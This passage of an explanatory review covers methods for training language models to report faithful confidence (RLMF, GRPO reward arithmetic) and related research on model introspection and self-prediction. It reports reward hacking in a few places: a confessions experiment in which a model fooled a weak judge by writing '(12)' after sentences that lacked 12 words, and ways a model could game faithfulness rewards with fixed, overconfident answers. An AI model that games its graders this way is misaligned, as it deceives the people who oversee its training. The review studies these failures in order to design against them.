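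Damani and colleagues note that an answer, once given, is either right or wrong, so its true chance of being right is 1 or 0. The p in the formulas therefore describes the uncertainty of a model with limited information. The best confidence the model can state is the share of right answers among answers that look alike to it. By training on an answer key, the model learns that share and learns to correct for its own overconfidence.

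For a reader who wants to know whether an answer is true, 70% is the more useful number. Results on TriviaQA support this. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained their model to state its confidence, which separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for a score based on the similarity of ten sampled answers. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging their model's stated confidence with LUQ's sampling-based estimate ranked sentences better than either did alone. In both cases, stated confidence added information about accuracy that agreement among samples did not provide, so the two measures were not equivalent.

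The corrections are also the part most likely to fail on new questions, because a model learns them from a particular set. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on other datasets. A reward for faithfulness needs no answer key, so it can cover questions whose answers nobody has checked. RLMF starts from such a reward.

Such a reward can fail in a similar way to the Brier penalty alone. If it depended only on the gap between stated and intrinsic confidence, a model could earn the maximum by giving the same answer every time and stating 100% confidence, without learning anything about its own uncertainty.

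## How does reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback work?

RLMF trains a model to follow each sentence of its answer with a number that shows its intrinsic confidence in that sentence. Another model then turns the numbers into hedges. Liu and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and to three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write a confidence after each sentence.
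2. The model rates its own answers to a large set of questions, and the researchers keep 2,000 of those questions for training.
3. Reinforcement learning with GRPO rewards answers whose stated confidence is faithful. Among the more faithful answers, it gives extra weight to those whose faithfulness the model judged accurately.
4. Another model rewrites the answers with hedges in place of the numbers.

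Keeping the numbers separate from the wording lets a developer change the style of hedging without repeating the compute-intensive training. It also avoids a weakness of reinforcement learning, which tends to settle on a few high-scoring outputs. A model trained directly on hedges might use the same phrase every time, and the faithfulness score would not penalise the repetition.

### Learning the format

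To make examples for the first step, Liu and colleagues take 200 questions from each of the ten datasets they later test the model on. The model answers each question 21 times. They keep the first answer, use the other 20 to estimate the model's intrinsic confidence in each sentence of the first, and write that number after the sentence. They train on 1,800 of the 2,000 examples and use the other 200 for validation.

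This step teaches some faithfulness as well as the format, because the numbers in the examples are the model's own measured confidence. It resembles FUT but uses numbers instead of phrases. It also trains the model on every type of question in the later tests, so only the reinforcement learning uses a single dataset.

The model receives the same standing instructions in this step and during reinforcement learning. They divide the scale into five bands, from "very low certainty" (up to 0.30) to "very high certainty" (above 0.90), and tell the model that it has "perfect privileged access" to its internal confidence. This claim is meant to elicit better numbers, and nobody has shown that the model has such access.

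Both training steps use LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The researchers chose it because it takes less compute and because they want to change how the model reports its confidence rather than its underlying abilities.

### Metacognitive data selection

The questions for reinforcement learning come from the training portion of PopQA, a dataset of factual questions such as who directed a film or where somebody was born. The model first answers each question in words, hedging if it is unsure. It then sees its answer and rates from 0 to 100 how confident it is that the wording is as decisive as its internal confidence justifies. Liu and colleagues keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. They call this metacognitive data selection.

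Active learning, a common alternative, picks the examples a model handles worst. To do that here, researchers would have to sample 20 more answers to every candidate question to measure how faithful the first answer was. The model's own rating requires only one answer and one short reply, with no answer key.

Liu and colleagues argue that the two ends of the ranking provide complementary training signals. If the model gives high ratings mainly to answers it is sure of and low ratings to answers it is unsure of, the combined set would cover both high and low confidence. The procedure does not guarantee this, because the researchers select questions without checking whether the ratings are accurate.

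The ratings describe the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so they can go out of date. This does less harm than an outdated label in supervised fine-tuning, because the ratings only determine which questions the model trains on.

### Five rewards for each answer

During GRPO, the model writes 32 answers to each question, which are also used to estimate its intrinsic confidence. If 16 of the 32 name Alex van Warmerdam as the screenwriter of *The Dress* and 8 name Harold Pinter, the model's intrinsic confidence is about 0.50 in van Warmerdam and 0.25 in Pinter. In early experiments with 16 answers per question, these estimates were less stable and the trained models did worse.

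Each answer receives five rewards. In the table, c is the stated confidence, g is the intrinsic confidence, and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Reward | How it works | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1 minus the average of (c − g)² over all sentences | 12 |
| Factual calibration | 1 − (average c − a)² | 1 |
| Correctness | a | 1 |
| Strict format | 1 if the format is perfect, otherwise −1 | 3 |
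| Soft format | From 0 down to −1, depending on the violations | 3 |

The faithfulness reward is a Brier-type reward that compares the model's stated confidence with its own consistency instead of with the truth. A perfect answer earns 12 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 17 points. Formatting matters a lot, since any departure from the required pattern lowers the score by at least 6 points on the strict reward. The model would lose as much on faithfulness by stating a confidence 0.71 too high or too low.

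The next table scores four possible one-sentence replies to the question about *The Dress*, all correctly formatted. Van Warmerdam is the right answer.

| Reply | Faithfulness | Factual calibration | Correctness | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Warmerdam, 0.50 | 12.00 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 | 16.75 |
| Van Warmerdam, 0.75 | 11.25 | 0.94 | 1 | 3 | 16.19 |
| Pinter, 0.25 | 12.00 | 0.94 | 0 | 3 | 15.94 |
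| Pinter, 0.90 | 6.93 | 0.19 | 0 | 3 | 10.12 |

The confident wrong answer scores far below the others, while the wrong answer that faithfully expresses low confidence scores almost as high as the right ones. Liu and colleagues write that they chose the weights so that faithful answers always earn more than unfaithful ones, but this holds only when the gap in confidence is large enough to outweigh the other rewards. In the table, the second reply overstates the model's confidence by 0.25 and still scores higher than the faithful reply about Pinter, because it is right.

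The weights also determine which number the model should state when its consistency and its accuracy differ. For a one-sentence answer with intrinsic confidence g and a chance p of being right, the average reward is highest at:

c = (12g + p)/13

In the earlier group of questions, a model repeats its answers 95% of the time but is right only 70% of the time. The factual calibration reward favours a confidence of about 93% on these questions, whereas RLCR favours 70%. The factual calibration reward therefore corrects very little of a model's overconfidence when the model is consistently wrong.

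### From rewards to advantages

The researchers subtract the group's average from each answer's total reward to get its advantage. If the 32 answers average 15 points, the four answers in the table have advantages of +1.75, +1.19, +0.94 and −4.88. GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same question, so it needs no separate model to predict how many points an answer should earn.

The original version of GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes eight answers that split 7 to 1. With rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the standard deviation is 0.33, and dividing by it changes the lone wrong answer's advantage from −0.88 to −2.65. In an even split, the standard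 deviation is 0.50, and a wrong answer's advantage changes only from −0.50 to −1.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the size of the effect for large groups. If a model gets a question right with probability p, the division weights a small improvement on that question by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1% or 99%. Without the division, every question has the same weight.

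Dividing by the standard deviation would distort the faithfulness reward in a similar way. If a model's intrinsic confidence in an answer is 1.00 and all its replies state a confidence between 0.97 and 1.00, their rewards differ by at most about 0.01 points. Division would make these trivial differences count as much as serious errors on another question, so Liu and colleagues leave it out.

GRPO then changes the model's parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over the 32 answers:

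min(r × A, clipped r × A) − β × KL

Here A is the advantage and r is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. Clipping keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For example, if ε is 0.2 and an answer with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%, raising that probability above 12% brings no further gain. This prevents a single batch of answers from changing the model too much.

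KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain that such a penalty keeps a model close to the kind of text on which a learned reward is accurate, and that developers who check answers with fixed rules can drop it. The rewards in RLMF depend on another language model, Qwen3-32B, which judges whether answers agree and whether they are right. RLMF keeps the penalty, with β at 0.1. The penalty also discourages the model from getting an easy faithfulness reward by giving the same answer every time with full confidence.

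### The metacognitive step

Everything so far is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for faithfulness. RLMF adds a follow-up question after each of the 32 answers. The model receives the original question and its own answer, including the stated confidence. It outputs a number from 0 to 1 for how confident it is that the stated confidence matches its true internal confidence. This number is the predicted faithfulness, F_pred.

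The actual faithfulness, F_gold, is the share of sentences in which the stated confidence is within 0.10 of the intrinsic confidence. The accuracy of the prediction is:

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

Z is 1 when the prediction is exactly right and 0 when it is as wrong as possible. For a one-sentence answer, F_gold is either 0 or 1, so Z is 1 minus the Brier score of the prediction. The prompt matches F_gold less closely for longer answers, because it is about the answer as a whole and does not mention the 0.10 margin or the share of sentences.

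The step adds little computation. If the judge compares each of 32 one-sentence answers with the other 31, it makes 992 comparisons per question. The self-predictions add only 32 replies of at most three tokens each, and F_gold reuses numbers already computed for the faithfulness reward.

To apply Z, Liu and colleagues split the advantage into two parts. One part is the answer's weighted faithfulness reward, f, minus the group's average for that reward. The other is the sum of the remaining weighted rewards, o, minus the group's average for that sum. Only the faithfulness part can change:

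- If f is above average, the advantage is (o − average o) + (f − average f) × (1 + Z).
- Otherwise, the advantage is (o − average o) + (f − average f), as in ordinary training.

Suppose an answer has two sentences, with stated confidences of 0.90 and 0.60 and intrinsic confidences of 0.85 and 0.30. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.30. Their squares average 0.04625, so the weighted faithfulness is 12 × (1 − 0.04625) = 11.445.
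2. If the group's average is 10.9, the answer is 0.545 above it.
3. Only the first sentence is within 0.10 of the intrinsic confidence, so F_gold is 0.5.
4. If the model predicts 0.8, Z is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.
5. The faithfulness part of the advantage rises from 0.545 to 0.545 × 1.91 = 1.04.

The other rewards also count toward the total advantage. If they average 4.6 in this group, a right answer would earn 4.94 and have a total advantage of 0.34 + 1.04 = 1.38. A wrong answer with the same confidences would earn 3.44 and have a total advantage of −1.16 + 1.04 = −0.12, compared with −0.62 without the metacognitive step. The step can therefore make training discourage a wrong answer much less if the answer is more faithful than average.

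Liu and colleagues multiply by 1 + Z instead of Z so that faithful answers with poor self-predictions do not rank below unfaithful ones. Multiplying by Z alone would shrink a faithful answer's advantage whenever its self-prediction was imperfect, and could reduce it to zero. It would not reverse the order for the faithfulness part, since zero is still above a negative number. With 1 + Z, a poor self-prediction never reduces an answer's ordinary advantage.

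### How much does the self-prediction matter?

PopQA questions take one or two sentences to answer, so F_gold is nearly always 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives the multiplier, 1 + Z, for each of these values paired with each of four possible predictions.

| Actual faithfulness | Predicts 0 | Predicts 0.5 | Predicts 0.9 | Predicts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
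| 1 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

The prediction has the most effect when all or none of the sentences are faithful. When half are faithful, it has little effect, because even the worst prediction gives a multiplier of 1.75. In the worked example, the faithfulness part of the advantage could vary only between 0.95 and 1.09.

As the column for 0.9 shows, a model that predicted 0.9 for every answer, faithful or not, would get a multiplier of 1.99 for fully faithful answers but only 1.19 for those with no faithful sentences. For such a model, Z would act as a second faithfulness reward, with a bonus when faithfulness came within 0.10 of the prediction. The multiplier also rarely falls close to 1 unless the prediction is badly wrong, so it strengthens the training signal from most above-average answers and leaves the signal from below-average ones unchanged. Both effects could improve faithfulness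 even if the model learned nothing about judging itself.

The central idea of Liu and colleagues is that a model that can predict its performance also gets signals about how to improve it. They describe RLMF as teaching the model to make such predictions, but it does so only indirectly. The model makes each prediction in reply to a separate prompt, and GRPO changes the probability of the original answer, not of the prediction. An accurate prediction reinforces the answer it refers to, so training favours answers whose quality the model can predict accurately. The predictions may improve too, because the same parameters produce both, but training doesn't reward them directly.

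A related method does train the predictions themselves. *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* (Kim, Jang and Yang, 2025) has a model solve each mathematics problem 16 times. In eight separate replies, the model predicts how often it will succeed, how long a correct solution will be and which concepts it will use. One of the rewards for a prediction is 0.01 raised to the power of the error in the predicted success rate. If the model succeeds half the time, a prediction of 60% earns 0.63 and a prediction of 80% earns 0.25. GRPO compares the eight predictions with one another, so it directly reinforces the accurate ones. The solutions earn rewards for being correct.

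In that experiment, a model trained only for correctness kept predicting a success rate above 80%, although its actual rate was much lower. The model trained with the extra rewards lowered its predictions until about step 80, after which they aligned with its actual success rate. This is evidence that direct rewards can improve self-prediction, but the experiment tested predictions of success at mathematics, not the faithfulness of stated confidence.

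### Why Z is not simply another reward

Adding Z to the list of rewards would be simpler, but a model could then earn reward by being predictably unfaithful. Suppose its intrinsic confidence in an answer is 0.20 but it states 1.00. If it correctly predicts a faithfulness of 0, Z is 1. If it instead faithfully states 0.20, but is unsure of itself and predicts a faithfulness of 0.5, Z is only 0.75. A reward for Z alone would therefore be higher for the unfaithful answer.

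Keeping the faithfulness reward alongside Z reduces this problem but does not remove it. The next table compares two one-sentence answers, with a weight of 12 on faithfulness and 3 on Z.

| Answer | Predicted faithfulness | Faithfulness reward | Reward for Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence off by 0.30 | 0 | 10.92 | 3.00 | 13.92 |
| Confidence exactly right | 0.3 | 12.00 | 1.53 | 13.53 |

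The unfaithful answer scores higher because the model correctly predicted that it was unfaithful. RLMF reverses this result. If these two answers made up the whole group, their average faithfulness reward would be 11.46. The unfaithful answer would be 0.54 below the average, no matter how accurate the prediction was. The faithful answer would be 0.54 above it, and its multiplier of 1.51 would raise that to 0.82.

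The protection is only relative, because the method compares each answer with the rest of its group. If all 32 answers state badly wrong confidences, about half may still be above average. An above-average answer that misses the 0.10 margin gets nearly the full multiplier if the model predicts that the answer is unfaithful. But the multiplier applies to an advantage that comes from being closer to the intrinsic confidence than the other answers, so training still moves the model in the right direction.

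### Rewriting the numbers as hedges

The last step turns the trained model's numerical confidence scores into words. It uses a list of hedges that people rated in two earlier surveys for how much confidence each phrase conveys. Liu and colleagues average the ratings for each hedge and sort the hedges into bins 0.05 wide. A sentence with a confidence of 0.62, for example, would get a hedge with an average rating between 0.60 and 0.65.

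For each sentence, the system draws 20 hedges at random from the matching bin. It gives them to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the original answer and a description of the reader and the style. The instructions tell the model to work one or more hedges into the sentence and leave every factual claim unchanged. They also warn the model that it will lose its job if it doesn't comply.

The random draw and the choice of 20 phrases are meant to prevent the repetition that FUT produces. When different samples named different producers for the film *Compliance*, one rewritten answer ended "though I'm not very confident in this answer" and another "but I could easily be wrong". The description of the reader allows further variation. The answers were for a student revising for a general-knowledge exam in one test setting and for a researcher checking facts for a publication in another.

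The rewriting step does not teach the trained model to hedge in words. Without that step, the model's sentences contain numbers, so a developer who wants verbal hedges depends on a second model to convey the numbers correctly. That second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also scores the decisiveness of the hedged answers when Liu and colleagues test the method, so any peculiarity in how it understands a phrase could affect both the wording and the score.

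### Human feedback and rewards for confidence

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model trains on those predictions. These people cannot see how consistently the model would repeat an answer, so if they prefer firm wording, the training will encourage it even when the model is guessing. The faithfulness reward and Z depend instead on the model's own samples, which show when it is guessing, and they require no human ratings.

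RLMF still uses outside information. Calculating the rewards for correctness and factual calibration requires the answers to the PopQA questions, although these rewards account for at most 2 of the 17 points. The hedges in the final step also rely on human ratings, but those ratings are about what phrases mean, so researchers can collect them once and use them with any model.

RLSF and similar methods also take their signal from the model, but they reward confidence itself, even in wrong answers. Other methods multiply the advantages in GRPO by a number based on the model's uncertainty. The multiplier in RLMF depends on how accurately the model judges its own report, which it can do well at any level of confidence. A model that repeats an answer in 30% of samples, states 0.30 and predicts a faithfulness of 0.9 has a Z of 0.99. A model that repeats an answer in 95% of samples, states 0.95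 and makes the same prediction has the same Z.

In practice, RLMF still slightly favours certainty, because the estimates of intrinsic confidence are noisy. If a model has a 50% chance of repeating an answer and faithfully states 0.50, an estimate from 32 samples will be off by more than 0.10 about 22% of the time. An answer that the model always repeats has no such noise, so a stated confidence of 1.00 always matches the estimate. On average, the noise lowers the uncertain answer's faithfulness reward by about 0.09 points, which is small next to the 1 point for a correct answer.

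## Do trained models read their own uncertainty or imitate it?

A model that has learned to state its confidence could be drawing on its own internal state, such as how strongly it favours one answer over the others, or on visible features of the question. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, and so imitate the style of faithful uncertainty without drawing on its internal state.

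RLMF's reward does little to discourage models from relying on such cues, because models are usually unsure about rare names. Suppose a model's intrinsic confidence is 0.10 for half of its answers about little-known directors and 0.50 for the other half. If it states 0.30 every time, it is off by 0.20 on each answer and loses only 12 × 0.2² = 0.48 of the 12 points for faithfulness. Liu and colleagues report that RLMF makes models better at predicting their own faithfulness, but the same cues could help with that prediction.

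### What each explanation predicts

| Test | If model A reads its own state | If model A relies on cues |
|---|---|---|
| A answers questions on a new subject | Its stated confidence still follows its own consistency | Its stated confidence follows consistency only if the cues carry over |
| Model B learns to predict A from the same examples | A predicts itself better than B does | B does equally well |
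| A's answers change but the question does not | Its stated confidence changes too | Its stated confidence stays the same |

A model could pass both the test on new subjects and the test with a second model without reading its own uncertainty. On new subjects, it could still rely on how rare a name looks, since that cue works in any subject. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that a model may predict its own outputs better than another model's simply because the two differ in training data or design.

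### Predicting accuracy before answering

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. The skill partly carried over to new tasks, but the predictions there were poorly calibrated. An experiment in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) suggests why.

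They trained ten small open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. About 90% of the questions were for training, and the rest came from separate categories, such as philosophy or ophthalmology. A probe read each prediction from the model's last layer.

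Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with two quantities that they could calculate from the probabilities a model gave to the options. One was accuracy, the probability of the correct option. The other was concentration (they call it output consistency), which measures how far the model favours some options over others:

concentration = 1 − H/ln M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when all options are equally likely. The table applies the formula to three invented cases, each with four options.

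| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Before training, the confidence models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the average correlation was 0.73. Part of this gain may come from using a probe instead of asking for a percentage.

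The trained model's confidence followed different things depending on the subject of the questions. The next table shows correlations for Qwen3.5-9B, which Yax and colleagues trained and tested separately on each subject.

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The other models showed the same general pattern. On the academic and medical questions, the correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than the correlation with concentration. On arithmetic it was 0.27 higher.

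Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, which closely resemble the additions, subtractions and harder multiplications in the training set, whereas ophthalmology is a separate topic from surgery. To check this, they tested every trained model on every subject. When models trained on arithmetic answered academic or medical questions, their confidence followed concentration more closely than accuracy. For models trained on academic or medical questions, this was true on every subject, including arithmetic. Across 38,581 individual test questions, confidence also followed concentration more closely, relative to accuracy, as the questions became less similar to the training data.

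The models' confidence first came to follow concentration, and the correlation between the two peaked early in training and then stayed stable. On academic and medical subjects, the models later learned their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but on the test questions their confidence still followed concentration more closely than accuracy. On arithmetic, their confidence came to follow accuracy more closely almost at once, on both training and test questions.

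The last layer of a model directly determines the probabilities of its answers, so the probe might have picked up concentration there. Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with a probe halfway through the network. The models still followed concentration, but on arithmetic their preference for accuracy almost disappeared. This makes it unlikely that the original result came only from the probe picking up concentration at the last layer.

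Both explanations seem partly right. On questions similar to the training data, models learn how well they do on particular kinds of question, as an outside observer could from their results. On less similar questions, they rely on something closer to their own state. The experiment doesn't show that this signal is entirely internal, since a question that looks hard might make any model's answers vary. Yax and colleagues also did not test whether a second model could predict the same thing. But cues from arithmetic, such as the size of the numbers, should be of little use in ophthalmology.

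### What this means for faithful and factual calibration

Faithful calibration requires something close to following concentration, so it is encouraging that models learn this signal early and apply it to new subjects.

For factual calibration, concentration is a proxy for accuracy that fails when a model keeps choosing the same wrong option. On the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B was far too confident on many such questions. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its true accuracy was often lower. On questions similar to its training data, a model can learn to flag consistent errors because it has learned from the answer key which kinds of question it gets wrong. That knowledge did not carry over to other subjects.

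Concentration also differs from intrinsic confidence because it describes a question rather than a particular answer. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.70 and another 0.30, its concentration is 0.56 whichever option it picks. A faithful report would be 0.70 for the first and 0.30 for the second. The models in this experiment predicted their accuracy before answering, so they could not make this distinction. RLMF models state their confidence after each sentence, and their reward requires them to make this distinction.

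### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict properties of their own replies, such as the second character of the word they would use to continue a sentence. The models had to make these predictions without writing out the reply or any reasoning. A second model then learned to predict the same properties of the first model's replies from the same kind and number of examples. The table gives accuracy on types of task not included in the training.

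| Model whose replies were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage did not come from one of them being more capable. More examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

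Another of their tests, closer to faithful calibration, measured whether models could predict how often they would give each possible reply, although their training examples contained only the most likely one. On lists of animals, training a model on its own replies reduced the average deviation from the true frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's replies reduced the deviation only to 21.3.

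Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any examples of self-prediction. Where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour should have predicted the old replies more often.

The advantage had limits. Models could not predict properties of long replies, such as the main character of a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change an answer under pressure from a user (74.5% against 76.5%). Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by internally simulating its reply, which would explain why it succeeds only when the reply is short.

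Evidence about correctness is weaker. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama 3 70B's answers better than Llama did. But correctness depends on facts outside the model, so a model that knows more has an advantage in judging any answer. Predicting correctness is therefore a poor test of whether a model can read its own consistency.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) identified another problem with such comparisons. They trained probes on the internal states of three models to predict which questions each model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, probes on another model's states usually did about as well as probes on the model's own. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicted one model's success would often predict the other's too.

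When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions. They gave none in mathematics, perhaps because a problem's difficulty is visible in its text. So models hold some private information about which facts they know. But the researchers used probes to extract it, and a model might not use it when stating its confidence.

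### Do models act on their own confidence?

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids self-reports by adapting tests that psychologists use with animals. In one game, a model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results it had seen. A model that detects its own uncertainty should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

Ackerman tested whether models relied on more than outward cues by statistically removing the influence of features such as topic, question length and human-rated difficulty. For some models, he also removed the influence of the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between a model's decisions and its earlier correctness was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. The remaining correlation with earlier uncertainty reached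 nearly 0.5 for the best model, which suggests that models used an internal signal even when it poorly predicted whether they were correct.

Cues often predicted the decisions at least as well as internal confidence did, and the models sometimes misread the cues. Several models passed on questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

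In another game, the model was shown a question again and told that its earlier answer, which it could not see, had been wrong. To change that answer deliberately, it had to work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told that its earlier response had been "lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. Random choice, added noise and a preference for implausible options all failed to explain the result for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1.

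These models, which had no special training for the games, show a weak ability to read their own uncertainty. Their results also show that models could be relying on cues instead.

### Changing the internal state directly

Correlations cannot prove that a model's report depends on its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for this dependence by altering the state. He calculated the pattern of activations that represents a word such as "dust", added it to a Claude model's activations, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the word and then identified the word correctly.

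At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. Adding the same patterns did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions, so the injections had not simply made it more agreeable.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, dispute what the models detected. They pushed four open-weight models towards a concept using only the wording of the prompt. The models often mistook this for an injection, which suggests that they detected something unusual rather than a change to their own activations. Singh and colleagues did not have access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested, so their result does not directly refute his. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour, though this ability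 does not transfer easily between tasks.

Singh and colleagues also argue that true introspection requires a model to represent its own state as a state, not merely to be influenced by it. Faithful calibration doesn't require this. If low internal confidence reliably caused a model to say "possibly", readers would get the right warning even if the model didn't represent its uncertainty as such.

Training might connect a model's words to its own uncertainty. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which light fine-tuning raised the detection of altered activations to up to 95.5%. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* examines confidence itself. After fine-tuning, the internal states behind a model's confidence reports contained more information about the uncertainty of its direct answers. Interventions on those states changed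 the reports but largely preserved the accuracy of the answers. This is the best evidence here that training can create such a connection.

### Why didn't confessions extend to hallucinations?

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to follow an answer with a confession listing any instructions they failed to obey. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that the confession earns a reward only for honesty, and that admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer. In one experiment, a model learned to fool a weak judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, but its confessions still became almost 100% accurate.

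According to Yona and colleagues, this honesty did not carry over to hallucinations, because a model cannot report an error that it does not represent internally. For example, a model that is sure that Sydney is Australia's capital does not represent that belief as an error, so it cannot confess it. Barak and colleagues provide some support for this explanation, finding that models more often failed to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally.

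The explanation works less well for guesses. A model that gives a different birthday each time does have a sign of its uncertainty, and it could confess that it guessed. The training signal may explain why it doesn't. Barak and colleagues note that the judge of the confessions doesn't need the correct answers, which lets developers use the method on many tasks. But a judge that doesn't know the right birthday can't reliably reward a model for admitting to a wrong one.

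Yax and colleagues' arithmetic results also count against a strict version of the explanation. When trained with an answer key, models learned to predict low accuracy even on questions where they consistently chose the wrong option, at least when the questions were similar to the training data. A model that fails to confess an error may therefore still be able to learn to flag it. Barak and colleagues have yet to test whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about another model's. That test would show whether confessions use private information.

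### The most informative test for RLMF

Yax, Binder, Ackerman, Lindsey and their colleagues tested models that were not trained with RLMF. Liu and colleagues' closest evidence on this question is that reinforcement learning on PopQA alone improved faithfulness across ten datasets. But the earlier fine-tuning step had used questions from all ten, so this did not test the model on new subjects.

A check that needs little extra compute could use the answers RLMF already samples. If a model answers "Alex van Warmerdam" in 16 of 32 samples and "Harold Pinter" in 8, and it reads its own uncertainty, its stated confidence should be higher for van Warmerdam. Both answers are to the same question, so a cue in the question can't produce that difference, though a cue in the answer could, such as how well known the name is.

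The most informative test would keep the question the same and change what the model knows. Researchers would pick little-known people about whom an RLMF model gives scattered answers. They would then fine-tune the model on ordinary text that mentions each person's birthplace but not their occupation, and that contains no confidence scores. They would ask about both facts and compare the model's stated confidence with its consistency. The table shows the expected results if 5 of 20 samples agreed on each answer before fine-tuning.

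| Question | Samples that agree afterwards | Confidence if the model reads its own state | Confidence if it hedges on obscure topics | Confidence if it trusts familiar names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace (taught) | 18 of 20 | Rises from 0.25 to 0.90 | Stays at 0.25 | Rises |
| Occupation (not taught) | 5 of 20 | Stays at 0.25 | Stays at 0.25 | Rises |

The question about occupation matters because fine-tuning also makes the name more familiar, and familiarity alone seems to have led Claude 3.5 Haiku to credit Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. Testing the model on people the text never mentions would show whether fine-tuning had made it more confident in general.

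The text should give a false birthplace for some of the people. A faithful model that repeats the false birthplace in 18 of 20 samples would state a confidence of 0.90 in it, just as it would for a true one.
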